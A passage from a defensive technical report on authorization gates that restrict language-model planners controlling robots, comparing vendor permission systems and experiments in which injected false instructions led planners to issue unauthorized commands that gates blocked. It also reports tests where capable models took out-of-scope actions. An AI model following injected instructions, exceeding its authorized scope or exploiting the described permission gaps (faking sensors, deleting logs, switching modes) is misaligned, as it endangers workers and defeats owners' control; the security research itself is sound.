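| 12 kg | 1.5 m/s | 13.5 J | Accept | Refuse |

The last command has more than two and a half times the permitted energy, although each of its values is allowed. Tighter ranges would prevent this, but they would also reject some safe commands. If the owner keeps the 12 kg limit, the speed limit has to fall to about 0.91 m/s for every box, including light ones that could safely travel at 1.5 m/s. If the owner keeps 1.5 m/s, the mass limit has to fall to about 4.4 kg. No pair of separate ranges accepts exactly the combinations that the joint rule accepts.

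Under the joint rule, the gate calculates each box's speed limit in m/s as the smaller of 1.5 and √(10/m), where m is the mass in kg. The cell's usual call moves 11 kg at 1.2 m/s, which gives a kinetic energy of 7.92 J, so an owner who adopted the 5 J limit would have to reduce the speed to about 0.95 m/s.

The calculation is only as accurate as the stated mass, and even the permitted difference of 0.5 kg from the scale reading affects the result. A 12 kg box declared as 11.5 kg could move fast enough to reach 5.2 J. Using the scale reading in the formula is better. The formula also omits the mass of the arm, which a real risk assessment would have to include.

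If a robot receives load and speed in separate commands, the authorization check must also store the first value to apply the rule that covers both. The permission table avoids this by requiring both values in each place_box call.

A rule-based policy can contain the energy formula, but CR 2.1 does not require a component to support rules that combine two values. A robot controller with a separate maximum for each value may still conform.

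### Authorized and safe

Authorization and safety are separate conditions, even though the 5 J limit makes an authorization rule look like a safety rule. Chepuri and Srivastava define each as a predicate, which is either true or false. An action a is authorized if it belongs to Π_M(s, t), the set of actions that mission M permits in state s at time t. It is safe if S(s, a) = 1, where S is the system's model of physical safety. Their system executes an action only if it is both authorized and safe.

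| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized | The planner calls place_box with correct values, and the cell is in order | The planner makes the same call, but a torn seal on the vacuum gripper will let the box fall |
| Unauthorized | The planner starts a maintenance program that slowly turns the empty gripper behind closed guards | The planner clears a protective stop while a technician is inside the cell |

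Both predicates depend on the state, so the same command can move from one entry to another without any change in its text. The place_box call becomes unsafe when the seal tears. The maintenance program may become unsafe when someone opens the guard.

Each predicate can also give a wrong answer. S describes safety only as its designers modelled it, so a model that omits the gripper's seal will rate the torn-seal case as safe. On authorization, Chepuri and Srivastava point out that a signature does not prove that a mission is safe or correctly written. If the shift leader signs an order with the wrong pallet pattern, the gate will enforce that pattern.

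Under the definitions, the check evaluates each action in a plan separately, against the state before it. The pallet sequence would therefore pass unless the state recorded that the pallet was missing. An engineer can extend the state to include the memory that Schneider's result requires, but someone has to decide what that memory should contain. Shivakumar and colleagues likewise note that their own system cannot enforce a requirement that nobody has put in the policy.

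Use control covers only whether a command is authorized. CR 2.1 permits rules about the robot's physical state but does not require them, and an authorization check with such rules would still not replace the safety controller.

### Permission that lapses after the check

A robot's movement takes several seconds, and the permission for it can end before the movement does. If a supervisor cancels an order while the arm is carrying a box from that order, the gate's decision to allow the movement was correct at the time but no longer applies. Zhou and Zhang describe the same risk for software agents, where delayed operations may outlast the approvals they depend on.

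Saltzer and Schroeder raised this problem for files. If an owner withdraws access while someone is using a file, letting that person finish may be unacceptable, but immediate withdrawal may cause serious disruption. With a robot, the disruption is physical, since stopping at once could leave an 11 kg box hanging from a vacuum gripper. Letting the arm finish would put an unwanted box on the pallet, but a person can remove the box later. The owner might reasonably let the arm finish if an order is cancelled but stop it if the pallet is no longer there.

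*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents an authorization system for excavators that covers both the wait before a movement and the movement itself. For example, an operator might approve a dump at one site and then close the site while the full bucket is swinging towards it. At approval, the system's gateway issues a one-use lease tied to the exact motion, the current permissions and the machine's position. Just before the motion starts, the gateway checks all of these again, allowing for a small drift in the joints. It locks the permission records during this check so nobody can withdraw a permission between the check and the start.

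During the movement, a monitor checks the permission every 10 milliseconds. If the permission has ended, the system calculates a stop that keeps the bucket tilted to retain the soil. Freezing the planned movement instead put a heavy strain on the swing drive in simulation. The excavator needs a new lease to continue.

Checking every 10 milliseconds still leaves a delay. At 1.5 m/s, the arm in the palletising cell would travel up to 15 mm before the monitor detected the change, and it would travel further while the system calculated the stop and the arm slowed down. Heydari Shahna and colleagues paused the excavator during that calculation in their loaded simulations. A real machine would keep moving, so their results do not show how far it would travel.

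Usage control (UCON) is a general model for permissions that need repeated checks. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, Park and Sandhu (2004) combine authorizations with obligations that someone must fulfil and conditions on the environment. For the palletising cell, the authorization could be the planner's right to call place_box, the obligation could be that an operator confirms each new pallet, and the condition could be that the guard door is closed.

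Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues, who formalized the model in temporal logic, identify two further features that distinguish it from ordinary access control. Decisions are continuous, so the system can end a use that it has already allowed. Attributes are mutable, so a use can change the data on which later decisions depend. In the cell, placing a box would mark its position as full, and the gate would check that record at the next call.

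UCON does not specify how a robot arm should stop while carrying a load, so engineers still have to work that out. Park and Sandhu also left delegation to later work, so their core model does not specify who a planner is acting for when it follows a delivery note.

The standard's reference to rule-based policies concerns the basis of a decision more than its timing. CR 2.1 allows a product to repeat the check during the movement but does not require it. FR 2 calls for monitoring the use of privileges, but recording that a movement continued after its permission ended does not necessarily stop the arm. An owner who wants the arm to stop when permission ends has to specify how often the system repeats the check and what the arm does with the box it is holding.

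## What robot products let an owner restrict

Robot makers mostly offer permissions for whole functions, such as starting a program, or for whole network interfaces. The integrator usually has to add limits on values, such as the 1.5 m/s limit in the palletising cell's permission table. Products from ABB, KUKA, FANUC and Universal Robots also differ in whether a software client can have its own account.

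### ABB's grants

Of the four makers, ABB documents the most finely divided permissions. An administrator sets up users and groups and assigns them grants, each of which permits a set of functions. ABB's *Struct Grant*, a reference page for programmers writing PC applications that connect to the robot controller, describes 22 grants in current use. A planner or a gate can have its own account, and ABB's *Security guidelines* recommend giving users and applications only the permissions they need.

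The table applies five of these grants to the palletising cell. RAPID is ABB's robot programming language.

| Grant | What it allows | In the palletising cell |
|---|---|---|
| ExecuteRapid | Start or step the program, return to its beginning, run service routines | A planner that may start palletising may also run service routines |
| ModifyRapidDataValue | Change the current value of any RAPID variable | A planner that may state the load may also change every other variable |
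| WriteIO | Set input and output signals, simulate signals, disable input and output units | A planner that may open the gripper may also fake the pallet sensor |
| LoadRapidProgram | Load and delete programs | The planner does not need it |
| SafetyControllerConfiguration | Configure the safety controller | The planner does not need it |

An administrator could give the planner ExecuteRapid and withhold the grants for loading and editing programs, which would enforce several refusals in the permission table. But the controller could not allow place_box while refusing a service routine, because one grant covers both. Switching to a different routine in the loaded program requires a separate grant, DebugRapid. An integrator can therefore limit the planner further by loading a program that only palletises. Stopping a program never requires a grant, so this part of the system complies with the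 rule that access control must not block a stop.

The load and speed are harder to restrict. If place_box reads them from variables, the planner needs ModifyRapidDataValue and can then write to any variable. In *UAS*, an old thread on ABB's user forum, DiMo asked how people could enter certain values through an application without general access to program data. Someone replied with some alternatives but conceded that probably none was exactly what DiMo wanted.

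ABB's programming interface includes application grants, separate from the controller's own list, which a developer might use to define a narrower permission such as "may set the load". On controllers with RobotWare 7, however, the interface returns an empty list of application grants, according to ABB's *Class GrantConfiguration*. ABB's *User Authorization system* explains how a PC application can look up the logged-on user's grants, or demand one and receive an error if the user lacks it. This is useful for explaining a refusal to a person. But if only the application makes the check, a planner that connects through other software avoids it.

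One grant, DecreaseProductionSpeed, does depend on the robot's mode and current speed. A user needs it to reduce the speed from 100% in automatic mode, but not if the speed is already below 100% or the robot is in manual mode. The grant seems designed to protect output, since it restricts slowing the robot down. If the owner of the palletising cell ran the arm at 60% to protect fragile boxes, withholding the grant would not stop the planner from changing the speed.

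The broadest grant, FullAccess, includes every controller grant except the one for configuring the safety controller, plus any grants that ABB adds in future versions. If an integrator gives the planner FullAccess during commissioning, the planner will also receive those future grants, which conflicts with the permission table's default of refusing access. The planner could also delete messages from the controller's event log.

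Withholding a single grant may restrict a user less than the grant's name suggests. For example, a user without WriteFtp cannot write to the controller's disks with a file transfer program but can still save a program there by other means. The administrator also has to consider which accounts people use. ABB's *2.4.7 Logging on and off* (2021) describes an option on the pendant of OmniCore controllers that logs in a default user automatically, without a password. Anyone who picks up a pendant with this option enabled has that user's grants.

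### User groups at KUKA and FANUC

KUKA's traditional user groups restrict what a person can do at the hand-held pendant. Everyone starts as an operator and can enter a password to join a group with access to more functions, such as expert or administrator. An external computer often connects through EthernetKRL, an add-on that lets a program on the robot controller exchange data with the computer. The user groups do not govern this exchange, so the robot program that receives the planner's messages determines what the planner can do.

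This lets the integrator have the receiving program compare the load with 12 kg and the speed with 1.5 m/s before it moves the arm. The same method works on any robot whose programs can read their own inputs, including ABB's. The check applies to every caller, even those the controller cannot identify. But anyone with permission to edit the program can remove the check, so the planner must not have that permission.

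FANUC's older controllers restricted access largely by connection. In 2021 the American cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory about vulnerabilities in them, *FANUC Robot Controllers (Update A)*, in which FANUC recommended two existing settings as mitigations. One limits access to the controller's web server by IP address, and the other closes unwanted ports according to a chosen access level. These settings can block the planner's PC from using a protocol, but they apply equally to every program on that PC.

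The newer R-50iA controller has password-based authentication and user groups, according to FANUC's *R-50iA*. FANUC's *LDAPS Client* describes an option that lets a robot check logins against a central directory server, so one administrator can manage permissions for a whole factory. The owner could create a directory account for a planner as easily as for a person, but the account would restrict the planner only on interfaces that require a login. The owner would have many interfaces to check. FANUC's *Providing Information of Product Data regarding “Connected Product”* lists separate manuals on Python, Modbus, EtherNet/IP and PROFINET, and Modbus in its basic form has no login.

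Some other makers protect functions with passwords that are not tied to individual users. On several Mitsubishi controllers, an owner can set separate passwords for programs, parameters and files, according to the manual section *15.5. Robot controller security function (Password Setup)*. The controller cannot distinguish a planner that has the parameter password from a technician who has it. Epson's *Security for Controller Ethernet Connection* assumes that customers keep the robot on a closed local network. Epson's controllers support a password for network connections but do not require one over USB, so a planner's PC connected by USB would not need it.

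### Universal Robots' remote interfaces

Universal Robots warns in its *Cybersecurity Hardening Guidelines* that some of its communication interfaces have no authentication or encryption. On such an interface, the robot cannot distinguish the planner from any other program that reaches the same port. The owner can only open or close the interface and restrict which addresses may connect.

Universal Robots' *Cybersecurity Requirements* permit only trusted devices on the local network and no inbound connections from adjacent networks. They also call for disabling unused interfaces and applying the most restrictive usable firewall settings. In PolyScope X, the company's newer operating software, a web traffic switch opens or closes ports 80 and 443. According to Universal Robots' *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment*, the robot's programming interface, the remote operating screen and some add-ons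 all use these ports. Opening them for the planner may therefore also open them for the remote screen and those add-ons.

The Dashboard Server, a network service for loading, starting and stopping programs, shows why permissions for whole interfaces are too coarse. According to Universal Robots' *Dashboard Server Remote Control Interface e-Series*, a client can also use it to set the operating mode. In automatic mode, a user can only play programs, while manual mode also allows loading and editing. Once a client has set the mode, the robot disables the mode password, and nobody can change the mode from the robot's own screen until a client sends another command to release control.

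Universal Robots intends this function for equipment such as networked key-card readers, and warns that the device should be near the robot. A card reader ensures that a person with a card is standing beside the arm, but a planner in a server room could send the same command with nobody there. If the planner can reach the Dashboard Server to start place_box, it can also request manual mode, which the permission table does not allow. The gate has to forward the start command and block the mode request, because the robot will not distinguish between them.

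### ROS 2 and OPC UA

Many integrators put a common software layer, such as ROS 2, between the planner and the robot. ROS 2 is open-source software for building robot applications from separate programs, called nodes. Nodes exchange messages over named topics, call named services and start longer tasks, called actions. The ROS 2 security tools, SROS2, provide certificates and signed permission files for groups of one or more nodes. A permission file lists the topics, services and actions that the group may use, and the communication software blocks all others.

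A planner can therefore have its own identity and be denied any access that the rules don't grant. But the rules control access to named channels and do not check message contents. A planner allowed to send goals to the action that moves the arm can request any position or speed that the message format can express. An integrator also has to turn SROS2 on and choose its strict setting, because the permissive setting lets nodes without valid security files run unprotected.

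Narrow channels can partly make up for this. The ROS 2 driver for Universal Robots offers the dashboard commands as separately named services, which ROS's *Dashboard client* lists. An SROS2 rule could let the planner use some of them but not clear_operational_mode or close_safety_popup. The Dashboard Server itself does not make this distinction. A rule based on the name is precise enough for these two services because they take no values. But download_program takes a program's name, so a rule based on the service's name cannot allow one program and refuse another. Even a service without values can do more than its name suggests. For example, brake_release also powers up the robot if it is off. These rules work only if the planner has no direct connection to the Dashboard Server.

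OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging data between industrial machines, can give finer control over access to variables. A server presents the machine as a tree of variables and methods, and for each one it can specify what each role may do, such as read, write or call it. The standard suggests roles such as Observer, Operator and Engineer, and an owner may be able to add one for the planner. A server can assign roles by user name or certificate and restrict a role to particular client applications.

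With such a server, an owner could let the planner's role write the load variable but not the speed limit. ABB's grant can't separate the two because it covers "any RAPID variable". But a role that may write the load variable may write any value to it, and a role that may call place_box may pass it any arguments. The machine's software can still reject values outside a fixed range, though it normally applies the same range to every role. Role permissions are optional in OPC UA, so a buyer has to ask whether a particular robot's server supports them.

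| Product or layer | Own identity for a software client | What a permission covers | Rules about values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABB | Yes, a user account | Groups of functions | One grant depends on mode and current speed |
| KUKA's traditional user groups | No, the groups are for people at the pendant | Functions on the pendant | Only in the robot program |
| FANUC R-50iA | Possible on interfaces with a login | Permissions of a user group | None described on the product page |
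| Universal Robots | Not on interfaces without authentication | Whole interfaces and network addresses | Only in the robot program |
| ROS 2 with SROS2 | Yes, a certificate | Named topics, services and actions | None |
| OPC UA with roles | Yes, a user or application identity | Individual variables and methods | None tied to a role |

None of these permission systems could enforce the palletising cell's whole table. The comparison with the scale reading and the combined limit on load and speed would need either a gate or a check inside the robot program.

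### Robot controllers with IEC 62443 certificates

Certificates for robot controllers are recent. In July 2026, KUKA (2026) announced that it was the first robot maker to reach SL 2 under part 4-2, with its iiQKA.OS2 operating system and KR C5 controller platform. FANUC, citing its own research, describes the R-50iA as the first robot controller with third-party certification to parts 4-1 and 4-2. The two claims can both be true if FANUC's certificate is for a lower level, but its product page does not list the level. On 6 October 2026, Techman Robot (2026) announced SL 2 for its TM AI Cobot S Series, after an assessment by the testing company DEKRA.

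Neither KUKA nor Techman published a separate security level for use control. An SL 2 assessment normally covers all seven foundational requirements, as DEKRA's did for an Advantech industrial computer (Advantech, 2026). If the robot certificates are equally broad, the controllers must be able to enforce authorization for software users and let an owner redefine the roles of human users. Such a controller would be considerably better than one with an open network port, but the owner would still have to check the manual to see how finely it divides permissions.

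Summaries of the security levels can also overstate what a level requires. ISA's press release *Commercial Off the Shelf Components Need Elevated Cybersecurity Protection* (2024) lists distinguishing individual non-human users as a criterion for SL 2, but CR 1.2 requires unique identification of software only at SL 3 and above. An owner with three copies of a planner should therefore check the controller's manual for separate software accounts rather than rely on the SL 2 label.

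Universal Robots' *Cyber Security Management Certificate* (2026) covers IEC 62443-4-1, on secure product development, but does not establish which permissions the company's robots offer. The testing company SGS verified DOBOT's CR 30H robots against the cybersecurity requirements of ISO 10218-1:2025. That assessment included access control, but ISO 10218-1 has no security levels to compare with those of IEC 62443.

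### Suppliers' conformity tables

A few suppliers publish their results requirement by requirement, which shows differences that a single level for use control would hide. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, for the Siemens supervision software, marks concurrent session control, supervisor override and dual approval as "Fail", so an owner could not rely on the software to limit how many sessions a planner opens or to require a second approval before it acts. According to the same table, the software does provide non-repudiation for software users, which the standard requires only at SL 4, so it can prove that a planner acted. The software also needs help from the surrounding system to check the authenticity of mobile code.

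The Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP) is an open-source project that maintains a Linux base for industrial equipment, and an integrator might build the gate on it. CIP's *iec62443-4-2-FR-2* marks dual approval as "N.A." with the explanation "This is for SL-4". It lists the work for supervisor override as completed because CIP has added sudo, a standard Linux tool for running commands with another user's privileges. But the same table states that applications have to implement the override themselves, so the integrator still has to build it.

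CIP's approach to authorization has a similar limit. It recommends controlling access to files and directories, with user groups for each network protocol. These controls could prevent the planner's account from editing the file that contains the permission table, but the gate's own software has to limit the speed in a place_box call because the operating system does not interpret the call.

At the other end of the range, SEW-Eurodrive's *Fulfillment of the requirements from IEC 62443-4-2* recommends compensatory measures that achieve a level "comparable to SL 1" once the drive is part of a system. SEW-Eurodrive also advises handling security events for audit records at system level. The owner of a cell with such a drive should not expect a usable record from it, so the gate or the robot controller would have to record the planner's commands.

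These tables use different labels for the same result, so a buyer cannot compare products by counting verdicts. For example, WinCC OA's "Fail" and CIP's "N.A." both mean that the product provides no dual approval. The suppliers wrote the tables themselves. A "Fail" is probably reliable, since a supplier has little reason to invent one, but a buyer should ask for evidence behind a claim of conformity.

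### Vulnerabilities that researchers found

Permissions restrict a planner only if the software that enforces them works. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues examined an ABB controller of the IRC5 generation. By exploiting software vulnerabilities, they could violate all three of the requirements they had set out for a robot: to sense its surroundings accurately, execute its control logic correctly and keep people safe. Someone who can bypass the permission system in this way does not need to be granted any permissions. The researchers reported their findings to ABB, and OmniCore controllers have since succeeded that generation, so the study is not evidence about the security of a robot bought today. It is still a good reason to install updates and prevent the planner from reaching the controller's network port.

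*Rogue Automation* (2020), by Maggi, Pogliani and colleagues from the security company Trend Micro and the Politecnico di Milano, covered the robot programming languages of eight makers, including ABB, FANUC, KUKA and Universal Robots. Many of these languages let a program read files, open network connections or load further code, and offer little or no way to restrict an individual program. The researchers also found published robot programs that accepted data from the network without checking it properly.

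A planner that writes programs may have a narrow account, but a program it uploads can use whatever the language permits once the controller runs it. The 2020 findings also weaken the suggestion that the robot program should check the load and speed, since programmers often leave such checks out. Universal Robots now tells owners to use add-ons and scripts that run automatically only if they come from trusted partners, and to verify the software's authenticity and integrity first. These checks do not limit what a program does.

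*On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes four vulnerabilities in how SROS2 enforces permissions. The researchers found them by building a formal model of how ROS 2 programs communicate and running a model checker, software that searches a model's possible behaviours for rule violations. In experiments on simulated and physical robots, an adversary could bypass SROS2's protection and obtain permissions that nobody had granted. The researchers proposed a fix based on a different form of encryption and reported the vulnerabilities to the ROS 2 developers.

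ROS 2 has had new releases every year since, so the results may not apply to a current installation. An integrator can test the function that matters most to a planner's owner by withdrawing a permission from a running node, trying to use that permission, and checking that the message no longer arrives.

### A read-only gateway for scientific instruments

Du and colleagues propose restricting agents through a dedicated gateway instead of relying on each device's permissions. Their facility's instruments use EPICS, a control system that represents each quantity, such as a motor's position, as a named process variable. The EPICS gateway would sit between the computer that runs the agents and the control system. By default, agents could only read a chosen set of variables. The gateway would grant write access only to the variables that a particular workflow needs.

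The main advantage is that the restriction applies to everything on the agents' side. An agent might change its own code or open a new connection from a script, but its commands would still have to pass through the gateway. The gateway could also log and limit the agents' traffic separately from that of ordinary users. Du and colleagues regard the gateway as the most robust place to separate reading from writing, with checks in the agents' tools as a second layer. They recommend this arrangement but do not report testing it.

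A list of writable variables has the same weakness as a list of OPC UA variables, because it can permit writing a motor's target position but can't limit the value written. Du and colleagues rely on the firmware, the control layer or the agents' tools to enforce such limits and to block forbidden combinations of instrument states. In the palletising cell, a gateway of this kind would let the planner read every variable and write perhaps three, and the robot program would check the values written.

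The gateway also does not prevent two permitted clients from moving the same instrument at once. Du and colleagues recommend a common lock that both people's programs and agents must obtain. One of their existing systems, the Bluesky Queue Server, provides part of this protection by executing measurement procedures and device writes one at a time, so it rejects an agent's command to move a motor during a measurement. It does not detect a person who moves the motor through a separate connection. The server's rule depends on the state of the instrument, and none of the robot makers' permissions above offers such a rule in such a general form.

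### How plants configure these products

Manuals and certificates describe what an owner can restrict, but not how many owners do so. Some restrictions are off by default, such as Mitsubishi's password protection. According to Universal Robots' *Securely enable external access to services on UR cobots* (2024), the company has shipped its software with secure administrator settings since PolyScope 5.17, but updating an older robot does not change its existing settings. Two robots with the same software version may therefore give the planner's PC different access.

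In a later safety notice, Universal Robots tells owners running software versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0 to update to 5.25.1 or higher. A robot first installed with version 5.10 may still lack the secure defaults after that update.

Even a formal security level can depend on how the product is configured. According to Rockwell Automation's *Requirements for Identification and Authorization*, its controllers need separate security software to meet SL 1, and the policies, user groups and permissions in that software have to be configured. To find out whether the integrator forgot that step, the owner would have to inspect the accounts, ports and grants on the equipment itself. Only inspections across many plants could establish how often planners run with more access than they need.

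## Experiments with authorization gates

None of the robot products above can enforce the palletising cell's whole permission table, so the owner has to rely on a gate. Researchers have recently tested two gates for robots, AuthGuard-R and the excavator system of Heydari Shahna and colleagues, and two related designs for software agents. In the reported tests, the gates refused the commands that their policies prohibited. The experiments give much less evidence about whether the people who run a plant would write policies that prohibit the right commands.

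### Instructions without a gate

A simpler alternative to a gate would be to write the permission table into the planner's instructions and trust the planner to follow it. Heydari Shahna and colleagues tested whether a safety prompt helps. They used two small Qwen2.5 language models as excavator planners and gave them ordinary prompts and prompts with an injected instruction, both with and without the safety prompt. Without a gate, 29 or 30 of every 30 prompts with an injected instruction led to an unauthorized command, for both models and with or without the safety prompt. A gate that checked mission and physical limits blocked all of these commands and accepted all the ordinary ones.

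Those models had at most 3 billion parameters. Larger models follow instructions better, but not perfectly. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 test runs with more capable models. Most came from a single agent. The instructions were part of the cause because, according to OpenAI, they listed the systems that were out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet.

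The institute's September 2026 finding on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, is harder to attribute to unclear instructions. Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model still took out-of-scope actions in a minority of cases when the task stated its scope explicitly. In a different test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model never went beyond the authorized target, whereas its predecessor did in 48% of cases. Newer models may therefore need a gate less often, but an owner can't know in advance which test better resembles a particular factory.

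### Refusing deviations from a signed mission

AuthGuard-R compares each action with the operator's signed mission. Chepuri and Srivastava tested it with two planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much smaller, openly available Qwen2.5 7B. The planner received the task and observations of its surroundings, but not the signed mission. One observation, such as the text of a printed note or an audio transcript, contained a false instruction.

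The researchers tried six kinds of deviation: a different goal, a different object, a larger area, an extra capability such as recording video, a parameter beyond its limit, and text from the surroundings presented as an authorized update. In half the trials, the false instruction followed a fixed template and became more insistent over up to three rounds. In the other half, a second copy of the planner's model read the planner's last response and rewrote the instruction. They ran ten trials for each combination of planner, method and deviation.

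| Planner | False instruction | Trials in which the planner followed it | Resulting actions that the gate refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed template | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten by a model | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed template | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten by a model | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |
| Total | | 109 of 240 | 109 of 109 |

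Chepuri and Srivastava did not credit the gate with the 131 trials in which the planner ignored the false instruction, so the last column measures only the gate. With the fixed template, Qwen followed the instruction more than four times as often as Claude. If an owner replaces one planner with another, the gate could therefore receive far more wrong commands, even if nothing else in the cell changes.

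A planner's overall rate can also hide a specific weakness. Claude followed only 11 of the 60 fixed instructions, but these included all 10 that concerned a different object. A planner like this in the palletising cell might reject a false change of speed and still pick up the wrong box every time.

The 109 refusals are weaker evidence than 109 separate tests would be. The gate follows fixed rules, so ten attempts to send a robot to the wrong room mostly repeat one comparison between two room numbers. Neither planner used an extra capability, so the live trials did not test the gate's check for extra capabilities. The trials are more useful for showing that real planners produce unauthorized commands, and that the software converting planner output into a standard format preserved the forbidden values well enough for the gate to detect them.

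For a separate test, the researchers wrote 11 unauthorized actions, including reusing an old mission and using one robot's mission on another. They chose actions that were physically safe, so a safety check alone accepted all 11. The safety check and authorization gate together refused all 11 and accepted all seven legitimate actions. Because only seven legitimate actions were tested, the true rate of wrong refusals could plausibly be as high as 35%, using the same type of 95% confidence interval that the researchers report for the planners.

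The gate accepted one action that the researchers had wanted it to refuse. In an early scenario, they intended to let a robot return to its base only if a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but they left this condition out of the mission policy, so the gate let the robot return. After they added the condition, the gate refused the same action. The researchers knew what they had intended and were examining each result, whereas a factory might discover such an omission only after the robot had abandoned its work several times.

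Chepuri and Srivastava call their results preliminary. Their gate checked actions as structured text, and no physical or simulated robot moved. They leave tests with a full simulator and ROS 2 to future work, along with larger comparisons against existing attacks and defences. The trials therefore don't cover changes that may happen during a movement, such as a box slipping or a person cancelling the order.

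### What each check catches

The excavator study covers more of this interval, from the operator's approval of a movement, through its dispatch to the machine, to the end of the movement. Heydari Shahna and colleagues compared 14 gateway configurations on 552 attack cases (23 types with 24 variations each) and 120 legitimate ones. Two of the attack types, 48 cases in all, could not produce an unauthorized dispatch under any configuration, so each configuration could allow at most 504 unauthorized dispatches.

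| Configuration | What the gateway checks | Unauthorized dispatches |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Nothing | 504 |
| Physical checks only | Joint limits, cylinder strokes and the speeds that the hydraulic flow allows | 504 |
| Schema and mission limits | Format of the command, permitted skills, destinations and numerical limits | 240 |
| Mission limits and physical checks | Both of the above | 240 |
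| Full checks at validation only | Everything at approval, but at dispatch only whether the approval is genuine, unexpired and unused | 120 |
| Full checks at dispatch, exact match | Everything again at dispatch, with the machine in exactly the approved position | 0 |
| Complete method | Everything again at dispatch, with a small tolerance for the machine's position | 0 |
| Complete method without freshness | No check that the request is recent and new | 72 |
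| Complete method without sources | No check of where each value came from | 48 |
| Complete method without revocation | No check for withdrawn permissions | 48 |
| Complete method without binding | No link between the approval and the exact motion | 48 |
| Complete method without scope | No check that the permission covers the action | 24 |
| Complete method with static permissions | No update when permissions change | 24 |

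The remaining configuration searched the prompt for suspicious wording. In a separate set of 32 simulated transfers with an empty bucket, this filter produced the same poor results as having no check.

Physical checks alone blocked none of the unauthorized dispatches, because a movement to the wrong place can be physically feasible. Adding them to the mission limits did not reduce the number of unauthorized dispatches either. But they were still needed to enforce physical constraints, such as a speed limit or the exclusion zone around a worker. In the 32 transfers, a gate with only mission limits let the excavator break a physical constraint 16 times, and a gate with only physical checks allowed 8 transfers to unauthorized places. The gate with both allowed neither and completed all 32 authorized transfers.

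Repeating the full checks at dispatch reduced the number of cases from 120 to 0. The cases involved permissions withdrawn after approval, a changed contract or target, and changes in the machine's state. The palletising cell could have the same problem if the gate approved a place_box call and a forklift removed the pallet while the call was queued. An integrator who keeps such a queue should have the gate recheck each call when it leaves the queue.

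Every total in the table is a multiple of 24, which suggests that each type of attack either worked in all its variations or failed in all of them. As with AuthGuard-R, the number of cases therefore overstates the strength of the evidence, and the number of attack types, 23, is more informative. The researchers also ran automated attackers that saw each decision and the reason for it, and used them to adjust their next request. These attackers defeated every configuration except the two that repeated the full checks at dispatch. The complete method withstood 5,120 of their requests.

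Another simulation included soil, with bucket loads of up to 1,719 kg. In one scenario, the operator closed the dump site half a second after approval, and the dispatch followed about half a second later. The gate that ran full checks only at validation let the excavator dump the entire load at the closed site. The complete method blocked the dispatch, kept the load in the bucket and finished the job after the site reopened and the gateway issued a new approval.

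### Permission withdrawn during a movement

Heydari Shahna and colleagues tested what happens when permission ends after dispatch. They closed the site at ten moments between 0.8 and 17.3 seconds after dispatch, under four combinations of soil and digging conditions. The bucket began to empty at 11.3 seconds. The table gives the largest amount of soil that reached the closed site in any run.

| Response to the closure | Site closed before dumping began | Site closed during dumping |
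|---|---|---|
| None, the movement continues | 1.23 m³ | 1.23 m³ |
| Freeze the planned position | 0 m³ | 0.24 m³ |
| Smooth stop without turning the bucket back | Not tested | 0.51 m³ |
| Smooth stop with the bucket turned back (complete method) | 0 m³ | 0.33 m³ |

The complete method reduced the largest spill from 1.23 to 0.33 m³, which is still about a quarter of the largest load. Some of that soil was already in the air when the site closed, so no stopping method could have kept it in the bucket.

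Freezing the position spilled less soil than the complete method but strained the machine much more. When the site closed while the excavator was swinging, freezing pushed the swing motor to its limit for up to 3.2 seconds, and the arm swung back almost 25° before settling. The smooth stop used 74% of the motor's nominal torque and settled within 2.1 seconds, but the arm could swing another 33° during the planned stop. A monitor may therefore have to let the machine move some distance even after it detects that a permission has ended.

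These distances exclude movement during the stop calculation, which typically took 142 milliseconds. If the palletising arm moved at 1.5 m/s and needed the same time, it would travel about 21 cm before it began to slow down. A faster program or a stop calculated in advance could shorten this delay. The arm would still need the safety controller to protect a person, because the study measured spilled soil and strain on the drive, not the distance to a worker.

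### Policies that a language model writes

In both robot studies, a person or trusted software had to specify what each task permitted. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write the policy from the user's request. It restricts software agents that use tools such as email and banking services. Its rules can limit both the tools an agent calls and the arguments it passes to them. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it.

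An agent may discover during a task that it needs more permissions, or fewer. The language model can therefore propose a new policy at any step, but a conventional program decides whether the change needs approval. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. The program, called an SMT solver, checks this by logic and covers all possible argument values. Any other change is an expansion, which a person or a preset rule must approve.

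Suppose the palletising planner is allowed to use pallet positions 1 to 24. It reads an order for twelve boxes, and the language model proposes a limit of positions 1 to 12. The solver accepts the limit because it only removes permissions. If a delivery note leads the model to propose adding movements to free coordinates, the solver classifies the change as an expansion, and the old policy stays in force until somebody approves the new one.

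On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a collection of attacks on agents, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before. The first policy, without later updates, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

These main results assume a careless user who approves every expansion. This makes the low attack rates more impressive in one respect, because the language model had to write good policies without help from a careful reviewer. But the results do not measure how well the approval step works, and the solver no longer prevents the permissions from growing when every expansion is approved.

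*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two objections to Progent. Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write by hand, and malicious text in a tool's output may cause the update mechanism to relax the restrictions. The solver prevents the second problem only if someone rejects the bad expansions. The first problem also applies to policies written by a language model, because the solver compares a new policy with the old one and cannot detect that the old one was too broad.

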